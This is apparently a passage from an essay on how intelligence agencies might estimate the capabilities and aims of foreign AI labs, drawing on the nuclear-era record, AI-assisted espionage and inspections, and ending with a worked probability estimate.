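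Because AI progresses quickly, intelligence goes out of date sooner, so misses should be more common than in the nuclear record. But labs release new models every few months, so analysts can check their estimates more often than nuclear analysts, who often waited years for a test. An agency could record a forecast of the next Chinese model's performance, check it within the year, and quickly build up a scored record. That would improve its judgment of models, but would do little for its judgment of aims, which releases don't reveal.

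Most leading AI developers are private companies that publish some of their research and sell their products abroad, unlike the secret state programs of the Cold War. This openness should reduce errors about what they can do. But private ownership also creates a new source of error about purpose, because analysts can mistake a company's ambition for a government's plan. Published research helps analysts only while labs keep publishing, and a lab that really was racing would have the most reason to stop.

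AI could help the analysts too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and plentiful but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will therefore matter more, although counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate. More data would probably help analysts most in finding clusters, which was already the easiest judgment. Disinformation would do the most harm where analysts depend on a few human reports, as they did with Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

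Better tools could also make rivals less willing to be inspected. A writer for War on the Rocks argues that AI analysis lets inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same data. A government might then refuse an inspection it would once have accepted, and its rival would have to rely on spying.

OpenAI, in a paper on AI and international security, suggests that the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when several powerful technologies were new at once. If so, the record of the late 1950s is a better guide than that of the 1960s. Until agencies have reviewed their own mistakes about AI, a government should assume that an alarm is between 1.1 and 3.7 times as likely when a foreign lab is racing as when it is not. If the government had thought a lab 20 percent likely to be racing, an alarm would raise that to between 22 and 48 percent.
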